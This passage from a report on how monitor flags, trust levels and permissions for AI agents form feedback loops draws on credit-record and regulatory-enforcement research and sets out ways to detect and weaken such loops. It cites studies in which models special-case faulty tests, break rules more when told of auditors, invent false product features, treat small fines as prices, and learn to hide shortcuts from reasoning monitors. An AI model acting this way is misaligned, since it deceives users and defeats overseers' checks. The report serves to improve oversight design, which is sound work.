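Under this rule, a false alarm can keep an agent at a lower level even after its readiness recovers completely. An agent with a trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16 has a readiness of 0.536, so it starts at level 3. If a false alarm lowers its trust by 0.24, the size of AgentCap's first penalty, its readiness falls by 0.12 to 0.416 and it drops to level 2. When someone discovers the mistake and restores its trust to 0.68, its readiness returns to 0.536, but promotion to level 3 requires 0.55. The agent stays at level 2 as long as its measurements don't change, while a new agent with the same measurements would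 start at level 3. To be promoted back to level 3, the original agent would need a trust of about 0.71, higher than it had before the false alarm.

Shihab and colleagues measure this kind of effect with a path-dependence index, which is the difference between the highest and lowest levels that possible histories can lead to for a given present condition. They constructed histories ending in each of 50 conditions, and the index was 3 every time. In the condition from the example above, one agent ended at level 0 and another at level 3.

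If the condition lasted, that three-level gap would shrink to one level. By the published thresholds, the agent at level 0 would reach level 1 after three qualifying intervals and level 2 after three more, but would rise no further. The histories were built to make the agents' levels differ, so the index doesn't show how far apart agents would typically be. But differences were common in ordinary simulated runs too. Even when Shihab and colleagues grouped conditions very finely, about half of those that recurred appeared at two or more levels.

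### How fast the rule reacts and recovers

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with four other policies on the same 100 simulated runs. In each run, the agent's condition worsened suddenly at interval 40 and began to improve at interval 60. The symmetric policy requires three intervals in a row for both demotion and promotion. Another policy applies TRAP's rule to trust alone, a third applies it to risk alone, and a static policy never changes the level.

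| Policy | Average delay before the first demotion | Average delay before the first promotion once conditions improve |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0 intervals | 10.7 |
| Symmetric | 2.0 | 17.1 |
| Trust alone | 0 | 15.1 |
| Risk alone | 0 | 2.3 |
| Static | Never | Never |

The policy based on risk alone recovered fastest, but about 24% of its promotions came while the agent's condition was still poor. TRAP and the symmetric policy made no promotions in that period.

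TRAP's faster recovery is less of an advantage than it looks. TRAP promoted the agent earlier than the symmetric policy in only 34 of the 99 runs where both promoted it, and at the same time in the other 65. Those earlier promotions may follow from TRAP's deeper demotions. If readiness falls to 0.18, TRAP sends the agent to level 0, from which promotion requires a readiness of only 0.25. The symmetric policy leaves the same agent at level 1, because it demotes from there only below 0.15, and promotion to level 2 requires 0.40. In such a run, TRAP's early promotion only returns the agent to level 1, where the symmetric policy had kept it. The measure also stops at the first promotion, so it does not show how long an agent takes to regain everything it lost.

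The delay grew with the amount of evidence required. Lowering the promotion margin from 0.05 to 0.03 cut the average delay to 9.2 intervals, and raising the margin to 0.07 increased the average to 12.6. Requiring two, three or four good intervals in a row gave average delays of 9.5, 10.7 and 11.7 intervals.

The symmetric policy's slower demotion helps when the alarm is false. In the earlier example, if someone corrected a false alarm within two intervals, the agent would lose nothing under the symmetric policy but would lose a level under TRAP. However, slower demotion also lets an agent that really has become dangerous keep its authority for longer.

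TRAP also has a serious gap in how it demotes agents. It demotes an agent only after a sharp fall from one interval to the next, so an agent that gets worse gradually can keep its level however poor its condition becomes. Shihab and colleagues tested this by spreading the same total decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They then counted how many of the 20 intervals of poor condition the agent spent above the level its readiness supported.

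| Decline | Runs in which TRAP demoted the agent | Intervals with too much authority, TRAP | Same, symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 100 of 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 4 of 100 | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 0 of 100 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 0 of 100 | 15.9 | 9.9 |

A rule of this kind can punish a harmless agent for one bad measurement, because mistaken flags are usually sudden, and it can miss a harmful agent that is slowly getting worse. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of readiness, or letting an inherited level fade after a period of stable conditions, but they have not tested either.

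These results come from simulated signals with one set of random draws. No real agent took part, and the levels had no concrete permissions attached. The simulations are good evidence of how the published rule behaves, since the lock-in and the missed gradual decline follow directly from the rule's wording. They provide little evidence of how often either would occur in practice.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority from whatever evidence is currently valid and relevant, instead of keeping a running level. For example, a company might let a trading agent act alone because it did well in tests that assumed a calm market. If the market becomes turbulent, the tests no longer apply, and the agent's authority shrinks even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Once the tests apply again, its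 authority can return without a probation period. Shajari tested a prototype in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, including some in which authority shrank and then recovered.

With such a design, withdrawing a false alarm would remove its effect immediately. A false alarm that nobody identified would still count until it expired, so the operator would have to decide how long flags remain valid evidence. Shajari also argues that an agent's authority should not automatically survive a change to its model, tools or memory, because the old evidence may no longer apply. The same reasoning would cover old flags. If the ferry company replaces the model behind its coding agent, last month's flags are weak evidence about the new model.

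### What happens when bad records expire

Lenders have long experience with records that expire. In the United States, credit bureaus must stop reporting a personal bankruptcy after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used this rule to find out what the information was worth. The date of removal depends only on the date of the bankruptcy, so a sudden change at that point is probably due to the removal.

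People whose scores were already fairly good gained the most. When the bankruptcy was removed from their records, those just below the middle of the general population moved ahead of another 19% of that population. Their credit card limits rose that year by about $1,800 more than the usual trend. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, because the rest of their record was bad enough to keep their scores low.

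The gain didn't last. Musto followed 96 people month by month and compared them with others who had started with the same scores. The 96 people's scores were 10 points higher when the record disappeared, 8 points higher six months later, and 10 points lower after 18 months. Taking on new credit automatically lowers a score, so Musto also looked at missed payments. In a larger sample, about three years after the starting date, people who had lost their bankruptcy record were more likely to be behind on a debt than their original scores predicted, and they owed about $8,200 more. Musto concludes that the removal led to excessive credit.

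This is good evidence that deleting accurate information can do harm, but two things limit the comparison with AI agents. A bankruptcy is a documented event, whereas most of a monitor's flags may be false alarms. The extra credit may also have caused some of the missed payments by leaving people with more debt, and an agent that regains a tool takes on no comparable burden.

Sweden's records of missed payments, called arrears, are somewhat more like flags. They include unpaid parking tickets and debts as small as 100 kronor (about $13), and some result from forgetfulness, accidents or legal disputes. Until October 2003, the main credit bureau deleted each record at the end of the calendar year in which it turned three. The bureau then began deleting each one after exactly three years, which cut average retention by about six months. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014)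 studied the effects of this change.

When a person's last arrear disappeared, the bureau's estimate of their probability of default fell by 14 percentage points on average. Over the following two years, their loans and credit limits grew by more than half, and their scores stayed better than before the removal. The reversal Musto found in the United States did not occur. Bos and Nakamura suggest that some arrears may have been accidents that were poor evidence about the borrower, or that people may have worked harder to protect a clean record once they had one. An earlier version of the paper, *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2012), reports that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of the removal.

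The shorter retention time also had drawbacks. In a sample of pawnshop customers, people whose arrears disappeared after exactly three years were more likely to default one to two years later than people who had waited longer. Lenders also became more cautious. After the government announced the change, people who received new loans had safer scores on average than before, although applicants' scores hardly changed. Total lending to households still rose and the overall default risk fell slightly, but lending had already been growing quickly, so the reform may not explain the increase.

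The United States keeps most records of loan defaults for seven years, while Finland and Norway delete them as soon as the borrower repays. For an agent, the Finnish approach would clear a flag once someone had resolved the problem behind it, even if the flag was recent.

### When others read the same record

A bad record can also do damage outside its original purpose. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) uses the same Swedish reform to study jobs, and estimates that keeping a record of missed payments for one more year lowered employment by 3 percentage points and annual wages by about $1,000. The loss of credit was only a quarter as large.

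The effect seems to come mostly from employers who check credit records. In the working-paper version, Bos and colleagues (2016) report that removing the record had no detectable effect on a spouse's income. If easier credit had helped the whole household find work, the spouse's income would probably have risen too. Lenders could see how many arrears a person had, but employers saw only a mark meaning "at least one". When the mark disappeared, people with many arrears got more credit and people with few did not, which suggests that lenders were already lenient with people who had few. Employment rose by similar amounts in both groups. The mark had therefore made people with one or two missed payments look as bad to employers as people with many.

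If other teams in a company see only an agent's tier, such as "probation", they can't tell whether the agent has one disputed flag or twenty confirmed ones. Deleting a flag from the monitor's database also doesn't restore the agent's standing in another system if that system has already copied the tier.

American evidence on jobs is different. *Bad credit, no problem?* compares people whose bankruptcy records disappeared after seven years with people whose records remained for ten. Removal greatly increased credit limits but had no measurable effect on employment or earnings. The two results may be compatible, because the Swedish records disappeared after only three to four years and covered much smaller failures. Still, the harm to employment in Sweden shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

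### Who pays when records disappear

When a lender can no longer tell who has a bad record, it has to spread the risk over everyone who might have one, including people with clean records. In 2017, American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where such records were common to those in parts where they were rare.

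Agents with clean records could be harmed in the same way. Suppose a company deletes all flags after a month, and its engineers know that deployment agents used to be flagged often. Because the engineers can't tell which agents caused trouble, they might require approval for every deployment, including those by agents that were never flagged.

Deleting flags from an agent's record can still be worthwhile, even if some accurate information is lost. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing bankruptcy records greatly benefits the people who had them and lowers total welfare only modestly. If most flags are false alarms, deleting them should do even less harm, because less of the lost information is accurate.

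However, letting flags expire cannot restore an agent's standing while the monitor stays strict, because new false alarms replace the old ones as fast as they expire. If flags expire after 500 checked actions, an innocent agent has an average of two on its record at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and more than 42 at a rate of 8.5%.

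## When linking scrutiny to record improves behaviour

Deleting an agent's flags also removes a reason to avoid getting them. When a bad record leads to closer monitoring and fewer permissions, the agent, or the team that runs it, has something to lose by breaking the rules. Under the right conditions, linking scrutiny to an agent's record increases compliance without more inspections.

### More compliance from the same inspections

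American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued violators and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, restate Harrington's model and test it with these numbers:

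| | Lightly inspected group | Heavily inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection in each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation that inspectors find | 50 | 300 |
| Effect of an inspection on membership | Violators move to the heavy group | Firms that complied have a 90% chance of moving back |

Suppose that complying costs a firm 200 per period. In the heavy group the expected fine is 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But a firm that violates also stays in the heavy group, while one that complies has a 45% chance per period of returning to the light group, where violating costs only 10 per period in expected fines. If the firm counts a cost in the next period at 90% of the same cost today, its total expected cost, starting from the heavy group, is

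- 1,500 if it always violates
- 877 if it complies until it gets out and then violates again

The firm therefore complies while it is in the heavy group. Economists call this effect leverage, because wanting to leave the group gives the firm a reason to comply beyond the limited fine.

In the long run, such a firm spends 31% of its time in the heavy group, and the agency inspects 29% of firms per period. If the agency spread those inspections evenly and charged everyone the higher fine, the expected fine would be only 88, and no firm would comply.

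Part of this gain comes from concentrating the inspections. An agency could pick 31% of firms by lottery, inspect them just over two thirds of the time, and get the same compliance while inspecting about 21% of all firms per period. But Cason and Gangadharan did not choose their numbers to save inspections, and a rule better tuned for that beats the lottery. Suppose that firms discount the future by only 1% per period, that the agency inspects the light group 10% of the time without fines and the heavy group 25% of the time, and that passing one inspection guarantees release from the heavy group. The agency then gets 29% compliance by inspecting 14% of firms, while a lottery would need 19%.

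Linking scrutiny to record works only if firms in the heavy group have a realistic chance of getting out by complying. If a passed inspection brings only a 10% chance of release, complying in the heavy group costs 1,737 in the long run, more than always violating, so the firm stops complying. Cason and Gangadharan saw this effect among 114 students playing firms. In the heavy group, at a compliance cost of 200, the students violated 37% of the time when the chance of release was 90%, and 81% when it was 10%. They responded less sharply than the model predicts, which is a jump from 0% to 100%.

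Inspections also need to be accurate enough to preserve the incentive to comply. If inspectors wrongly fail some compliant firms, which then pay the fine and stay in the heavy group, the same calculation shows that complying remains worthwhile until about 43% of compliant firms are wrongly failed. An inspection of an AI agent may cover many actions, each of which could trigger a false alarm. If it covers 50 actions and a single flag counts as a failure, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action wrongly fails an innocent agent 18% of the time, which preserves the incentive. At a rate of 8.5%, it fails the agent 99% of the time, and behaving well is no longer worthwhile. Cason and Gangadharan also note that in a version with a third group that firms can never leave, false alarms eventually put every firm there.

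Good standing under Harrington's rule is not evidence of good conduct. Firms with moderate costs comply in the heavy group but violate in the light one, and students in the light group violated 89% of the time at the same cost and the higher chance of release. An agent that responded to incentives this way would behave worse once it had earned more freedom than when its operator was watching it closely.

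Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives a cheaper rule that moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random and releases them only when an inspection finds them complying. For AI agents, such a rule would have another advantage, because a false alarm could delay an agent's release from the group but could not put it there.

Evidence from real firms gives some support to linking inspections to records. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study in which American pulp and paper firms faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters after a violation, and another in which inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites only slightly deterred later violations. Fines seem to matter more. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by two thirds on average in the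 following year, while other sanctions had no detectable effect. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation for the compliance that puzzled Harrington, suggesting that an agency may tolerate some violations to get more compliance elsewhere.

### Stopping a compromised agent quickly

Linking permissions to flags can help even if the agent ignores its record. Suppose that planted instructions have turned an agent against its user, and it attempts 100 harmful actions. If the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, and blocks only the actions it flags, 17 get through on average. If the first flag also suspends the agent, the average falls to 0.2. The benefit is smaller when misses cluster, as false alarms do.

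Suspending agents after one flag also affects almost every busy agent eventually. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an innocent agent has a 98% chance of at least one flag in 1,000 checked actions. In the opening example, about six in seven flags were false, so a suspension is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about six times as much harm in a true case as a needless suspension causes. A suspension of a few minutes, until someone can review the flag, will often meet that test, but one that lasts for weeks needs much stronger evidence.

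Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, show that enforcement can contain AI agents without deterring them. They tested six models in 17,420 runs on simulated work with sensitive records. In some runs, software only logged forbidden tool calls, while in others it blocked them and removed personal data from the results. This enforcement reduced leaks of personal information in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. The models received no warning and could learn about the enforcement only from a refusal, so the experiment does not show whether an announced penalty would have deterred them.

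### Do agents behave better when they think someone is watching?

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents with low trust, and minimal intervention for those with high reputations. It argues that the prospect of losing future earnings would encourage agents to act reliably. Such deterrence works only if an agent, or someone who controls it, anticipates the loss and changes its behaviour. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, found no counterpart to classical deterrence in those it compared.

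Experiments in which researchers told agents about monitoring have produced mixed results. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The model often cheated by writing a special case for that test. Adding one sentence to its instructions made a large difference:

| What the added sentence said | Tasks on which the model cheated, out of 60 |
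|---|---|
| (no sentence) | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The notices did not noticeably reduce honest success on ordinary tasks. But the most effective sentence mentioned no observer, so the others may have worked by reminding the model of a rule rather than by making it expect detection. A further test supports this explanation. Ghosh offered the model a second tool that was supposedly unrecorded, and it cheated on only 4 of 60 tasks, never through that tool.

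In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) told agents that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%, but the rates for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models hardly changed. In the planned analysis, which did not include Kimi or Gemini, the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Threatening agents with shutdown did not change how often they cheated. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs when told to follow the specification if a test contradicted it.

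Telling agents that they are monitored can even make them break rules more often. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams with a shared chat and told them not to discuss their tasks. Agents who were also told that an auditor reviewed the chat broke this rule about twice as often as those who weren't. The notice may have drawn their attention to the chat, or made it seem a suitable place to report problems.

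### Do agents protect their own standing?

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play a one-round game in which each player could cooperate or betray the other. They told some models that their choice would change a public score visible to future opponents, and told others that their choice was anonymous. The public score raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among models trained to reason at length and by 3.9 points among models without that training.

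Telling an agent about penalties can also make it comply less. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve models to choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. Certified suppliers cost about $2,400 more. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when its instructions mentioned no penalty, but only 34% of the time when they mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it obeyed every time again. The model seems to have treated the weak penalty as a price for breaking the rule. In another version, news that a similar company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. However, these fines fell on the agent's company and did not change the agent's own permissions.

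The closest test of an agent's response to its own standing comes from a simulated marketplace. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, used language models as merchants that could invent product features to attract buyers. The platform saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. Each merchant had a rating r between 0 and 1, which it saw as stars, and a lower rating reduced its sales. After each round, the platform added ρ(1 − r) to the rating, the same form of recovery as in AgentCap, and subtracted

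c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, c sets the size of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty proportional to all complaints.

The falling rating alone barely changed what merchants wrote. When their rating dropped, some merchants also received a short note with instructions to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have lowered them. In the version that kept this lesson in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A general note of the same length, sent at the same times, had almost no effect. Explaining in every round how lying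 would reduce their sales made merchants talk about correcting themselves, but about half of the features they added were still false.

These results suggest that a score in a database will not by itself deter an agent. The operator may have to tell the agent about each loss and remind it in later sessions. Without memory, the merchants started inventing features again once their ratings recovered, much as firms do in Harrington's light group. The four models are well behind current ones, which may plan further ahead.

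None of these experiments tested whether an agent takes fewer harmful actions when a bad record could cost it permissions. It is therefore unknown whether the loop deters AI agents, and the supervision trials on people give only limited reason to expect that it does. Deterrence may work better on the people responsible for an agent, since a team whose agent keeps losing tools has a commercial reason to fix it.

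### When good conduct stops paying

Incentives fail when careful and careless people can expect nearly the same treatment. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model employers who cannot directly observe whether a worker has invested in skills. Workers who expect employers to doubt them have less to gain from investing, and if few of them invest, the doubts turn out to be correct.

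A simplified example shows how. A job is worth $10,000 more to a worker than the alternative. Training qualifies people for it, at a cost that varies evenly across the group from nothing to $6,000. The employer sees only a test result:

| Test result | Qualified people | Unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 1% |
| Middle | 70% | 39% |
| Low | 10% | 60% |

The employer hires anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. If it expects 83% of the group to be qualified, it accepts a middle result. Training then raises a person's chance of getting the job from 40% to 90%, which is worth $5,000, so the 83% whose training costs less than that invest in it. If the employer expects 32% to be qualified, it accepts only a high result. Training then raises the chance from 1% to 20%, which is worth $1,900, and 32% invest, so the same group can fulfil either expectation.

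The ferry company's engineers face a similar choice about whether to make their agent ask for confirmation before each deletion, which takes extra time. This is worthwhile if the monitor allows confirmed deletions and blocks the rest. If it blocks nearly every deletion by an agent with low standing, the extra care gains them little, and they may not bother.

Researchers at Microsoft Research extended the model to assessment rules learned from data. In their example, qualified students in one group score above 1200 on an admissions test, and those in another score above 1500. A university that starts with a threshold of 1400 discourages the first group from studying. It then sees fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500, and raises the threshold to 1500. Separate rules for each group can make matters worse when no rule is free of error, but subsidising the disadvantaged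 group's investment raised its qualification rate in every case the researchers studied. For an agent with low standing, a subsidy might mean extra engineering help or access to a test server.

The bad outcome is not inevitable. Carlin, Kidd and Pot tested Coate and Loury's model in a laboratory and found that people invested more than the theory predicted (*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*).

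### Penalties that teach concealment

A penalty can also reduce the evidence of misconduct more than the misconduct itself. Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. Ghosh cites a deliberate experiment by Baker and colleagues in 2025 that had a similar outcome. Too much training against a monitor that read a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intent while it kept cheating.

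Both cases involved feedback in training, which changes the model itself. Withdrawing a permission leaves the model unchanged, so neither case shows that ordinary restrictions teach agents to hide. That risk would arise if a company used its monitor's flags as training penalties, or if an agent could remember which behaviour had led to its losing permissions. *Deviant Machines* warns that penalties in training may teach evasion unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor.

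### False alarms that outsiders provoke

Linking flags to permissions may also let outsiders restrict an agent they do not control. For comparison, many services lock an account after several wrong passwords, which stops a thief from guessing but also lets anyone who knows the account name shut out its owner. Similarly, an outsider who could make a monitor flag a sound agent might get it demoted. The target could be a competitor's agent, or one that protects a system the outsider wants to attack.

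How much an outsider can gain by provoking a flag depends on the penalty. If a flag blocks one action and the agent finds another way, there is little point in provoking it. If a few flags remove permissions indefinitely, or restrict every agent on an account, provoking them becomes much more attractive. Immediate suspension limits a hijacked agent, but it also makes a provoked false alarm take effect at once.

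An operator can ease this conflict by treating the suspension and the record separately. A burst of flags may mean that someone is attacking the agent, which can be a good reason to pause it. Its standing can stay the same until someone confirms that it did something wrong.

When agents rate one another, an agent can also damage a rival by reporting it falsely. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes that agents caught making dishonest reports lose a deposit, some of their own reputation, and possibly the chance to join later projects. These penalties may deter participants with something to lose, but the operator cannot impose them on an outsider it cannot identify. An allowance for mistaken complaints, like the one in the simulated marketplace, would not fully protect agents either, because a deliberate campaign of false complaints could exceed it.

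## How to detect a feedback loop and weaken it

An agent with low standing may collect more flags because it behaves worse or because its operator treats it differently. The operator can separate these explanations with an experiment, but not with a chart of past flags. The operator runs many copies of one agent with the same model, tools and instructions, and assigns each copy's standing at random. If the copies with lower standing then collect clearly more flags, their lower standing is the cause.

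### Measuring loop gain

Suppose the ferry company adds one fictitious flag to the records of half the copies and then lets its usual rules run. Over the next month, the copies without it average 2.0 real flags and the copies with it average 2.5. One extra flag has therefore led to 0.5 more. This total, E, includes later rounds, in which the further flags cause flags of their own, so E = g + g² + … = g/(1 − g). Solving for the loop gain gives

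g = E / (1 + E)

An E of 0.5 means a gain of 0.33, and an E of 4 means a gain of 0.8. The formula works only if the effect has died away by the end of the test. If the two groups are still drifting apart, the gain may be 1 or more.

The company can also hold each copy's standing at its assigned level throughout. It can then calculate g directly by multiplying the number of extra flags per day by the number of days a real flag would keep the copy's standing lowered.

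Flags are rare, so the test needs many copies. If flags arrived independently, about 140 copies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2.0 and 2.5 flags per copy. Real flags cluster, so the test needs more copies than that.

A live experiment measures the whole loop but doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. To isolate the monitor's effect, the company can record a batch of actions and run the same batch through the monitor at each level of strictness. The agent's behaviour is fixed in this test, so any extra flags come from the monitor.

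| What differs between the groups | What the test uses | Where extra flags come from |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | The same recorded actions | More checks, or a lower bar for suspicion |
| Whether the monitor sees the agent's standing | The same recorded actions | The record's influence on the verdict |
| Permissions | Live trial tasks | Retries and workarounds |
| Standing, with all its usual effects | Live trial tasks | The whole loop |

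A monitor may judge the same action differently on different runs, so each comparison needs several repetitions.

### Loops that run through unknown routes

In a large system, engineers may not know every way in which a score affects later scores. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) introduces a test for feedback that doesn't require this knowledge. Its example is a search engine that scores how newsworthy each result is. If the engine displays high-scoring results more prominently, more people click on them, and the extra clicks raise their scores further.

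The test adds a small random amount to each score before the rest of the system uses it. Nothing else in the world is related to this noise, so if later scores rise and fall with it, the system must contain a loop. When the effect is proportional, its size is

β = covariance of the next score with the noise / variance of the noise

A β of 0.3 means that adding one point to today's score raises the next score by 0.3 points. The standard error of β is roughly s/(v√n), where s is the standard deviation of the scores from other causes, v is the standard deviation of the added noise and n is the number of observations. If s is 10 points and v is 2 points, 10,000 observations give a standard error of 0.05.

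With a standing score, the noise should go only into the copy that the monitor and the permission software read. If it also went into the stored record, today's noise would still be there tomorrow even without a loop.

Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 50,000 records from a search engine's classifier, after adding artificial feedback to the historical data. They recovered the feedback's approximate shape, even though it broke one of the method's assumptions. They had good reason to expect a jump at one particular score and built that into the analysis. Operators who assign permissions in tiers also know where the jumps are, but they can learn little about agents far from a boundary by adding small amounts of noise.

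### Why reviewing the flags is not enough

A company might instead ask people to check whether the monitor's flags are correct. This measures precision, which can stay the same while a loop grows. Suppose two identical agents each perform 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has the error rates from the opening example.

| | Agent in good standing | Agent in poor standing |
|---|---|---|
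| Share of actions checked | 20% | 100% |
| Flags | 12 | 58 |
| Correct flags | 1.6 | 8 |
| Precision | 14% | 14% |

Someone who reviewed every flag would find the monitor equally accurate for both agents. To see that the second agent's longer record came from heavier checking, the reviewer would also need the number of checks on each agent. If the monitor's threshold for flagging has also dropped, the reviewer would need its verdicts on the same actions at the usual threshold.

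### Simulating the rules before launch

Operators can look for a loop before it affects any agent. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes software that simulates how an automated decision system and its surroundings change each other over time. A developer supplies the design choices being considered, a measure of unfairness and a model of how the surroundings respond to decisions. The software simulates each combination of settings repeatedly until the average result is stable. It then fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each setting explains.

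She and colleagues tried it on three cases.

| Case | Combinations | Simulated runs | Change in unfairness | Most influential setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | 768 | 6,844 | Gap in approvals between Black and White applicants grew by 3.2% on average | The bank's lending policy (77% of the variation) |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | Gap between men's and women's average scores grew from 0.3% to 2.9% | The type of model (97%) |
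| Predictive policing | 105 | 2,304 | Inequality between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5% | The chance of discovering crime outside the predicted hotspots (69%) |

In the lending case, a bank that maximised profit surprisingly produced less long-term unfairness than one that tried to approve creditworthy applicants from both groups at equal rates. One possible reason is that loans to people who then default damage their credit scores. In the policing case, finding more of the crime outside hotspots made the system fairer, which suggests that an agent operator should keep checking agents with few flags. But the fairest of the policing settings that She and colleagues compared also found fewer crimes.

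Simulating all the combinations of settings took 2.3 hours for lending and almost five days for policing. Testing only a selection, in which every pair of settings appeared together at least once, reduced the time. For lending, 33 combinations and six minutes were enough to produce a similar ranking.

They compared the results only with earlier mathematical studies, including the urn model of policing, and not with real events. The conclusions were similar, but this is fairly weak support because models with similar assumptions tend to agree. An agent operator can do better by putting measured false-alarm rates into the simulation and comparing its forecasts with results from trial copies of the agent. For the ferry company, even a crude simulation would have shown an innocent agent's score falling to zero.

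### Random audits

A random audit checks items picked by chance, so its result doesn't depend on an agent's standing. This keeps reviewers' past choices about where to look from affecting what the record contains now.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects about 15,000 tax returns a year at random within groups and examines them almost line by line, according to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. It uses these audits to estimate how much tax people underpay. Its other audits concentrate on returns with a high risk score, which the IRS builds from the random audits alone, so the results of past targeting cannot feed back into the score.

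An agent operator could copy this rule. Targeted checks would still block harmful actions, but only the results of random audits would change an agent's standing.

However, much of the effort in random audits goes to checking people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues simulated several ways to combine the two kinds of audit, using data from real random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method chose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000 and received the results a year later.

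| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate of average underpayment | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
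| Weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

The weighted lottery sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and picks at random within each group, at a higher rate in the riskier ones. Every return's chance of selection is known, so inverse-probability weighting can correct the estimate. This method removed nearly all the bias and found almost as much unpaid tax as pure targeting.

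However, any one estimate from the lottery could be far off. Its typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 31%, compared with 19% for pure targeting, 15% for random selection and 10% for the mixture. Henderson and colleagues still reject the biased methods for many government uses, where agencies must produce provably unbiased estimates. An agent operator without such a duty might reasonably choose the mixture. In the paper's simulation, reserving even 10% of audits for a random sample cut the bias by more than half.

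### How many random checks an operator needs

To estimate a harm rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

| Harm rate | Margin | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.5 percentage points | 1,500 |
| 1% | ±0.2 points | 9,500 |
| 1% | ±0.1 points | 38,000 |
| 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,000 |

At three minutes each, 1,500 checks take a person 75 hours. The ferry company's agent needs about eight days to perform that many actions, and more than six months to perform 38,000. Random audits are therefore better for estimating rates across many agents than for judging one. A smaller sample can still rule out a high rate of harm in a single agent. If 300 random checks find no harm, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agent's actions are harmful.

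These numbers assume that the auditor is always right. If the monitor does the auditing and has Anthropic's measured error rates, it will flag about 0.48% of actions when only 0.1% are harmful. More checks would only make the operator more confident in a figure nearly five times too high. The true rate can be recovered as

true rate = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

where R is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and F is its false-alarm rate. But the answer is very sensitive to F. If the operator believed that F was 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the formula would give a negative harm rate. For rare harms, random audits need a person or some other check that is more accurate than the monitor.

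### Planted test cases

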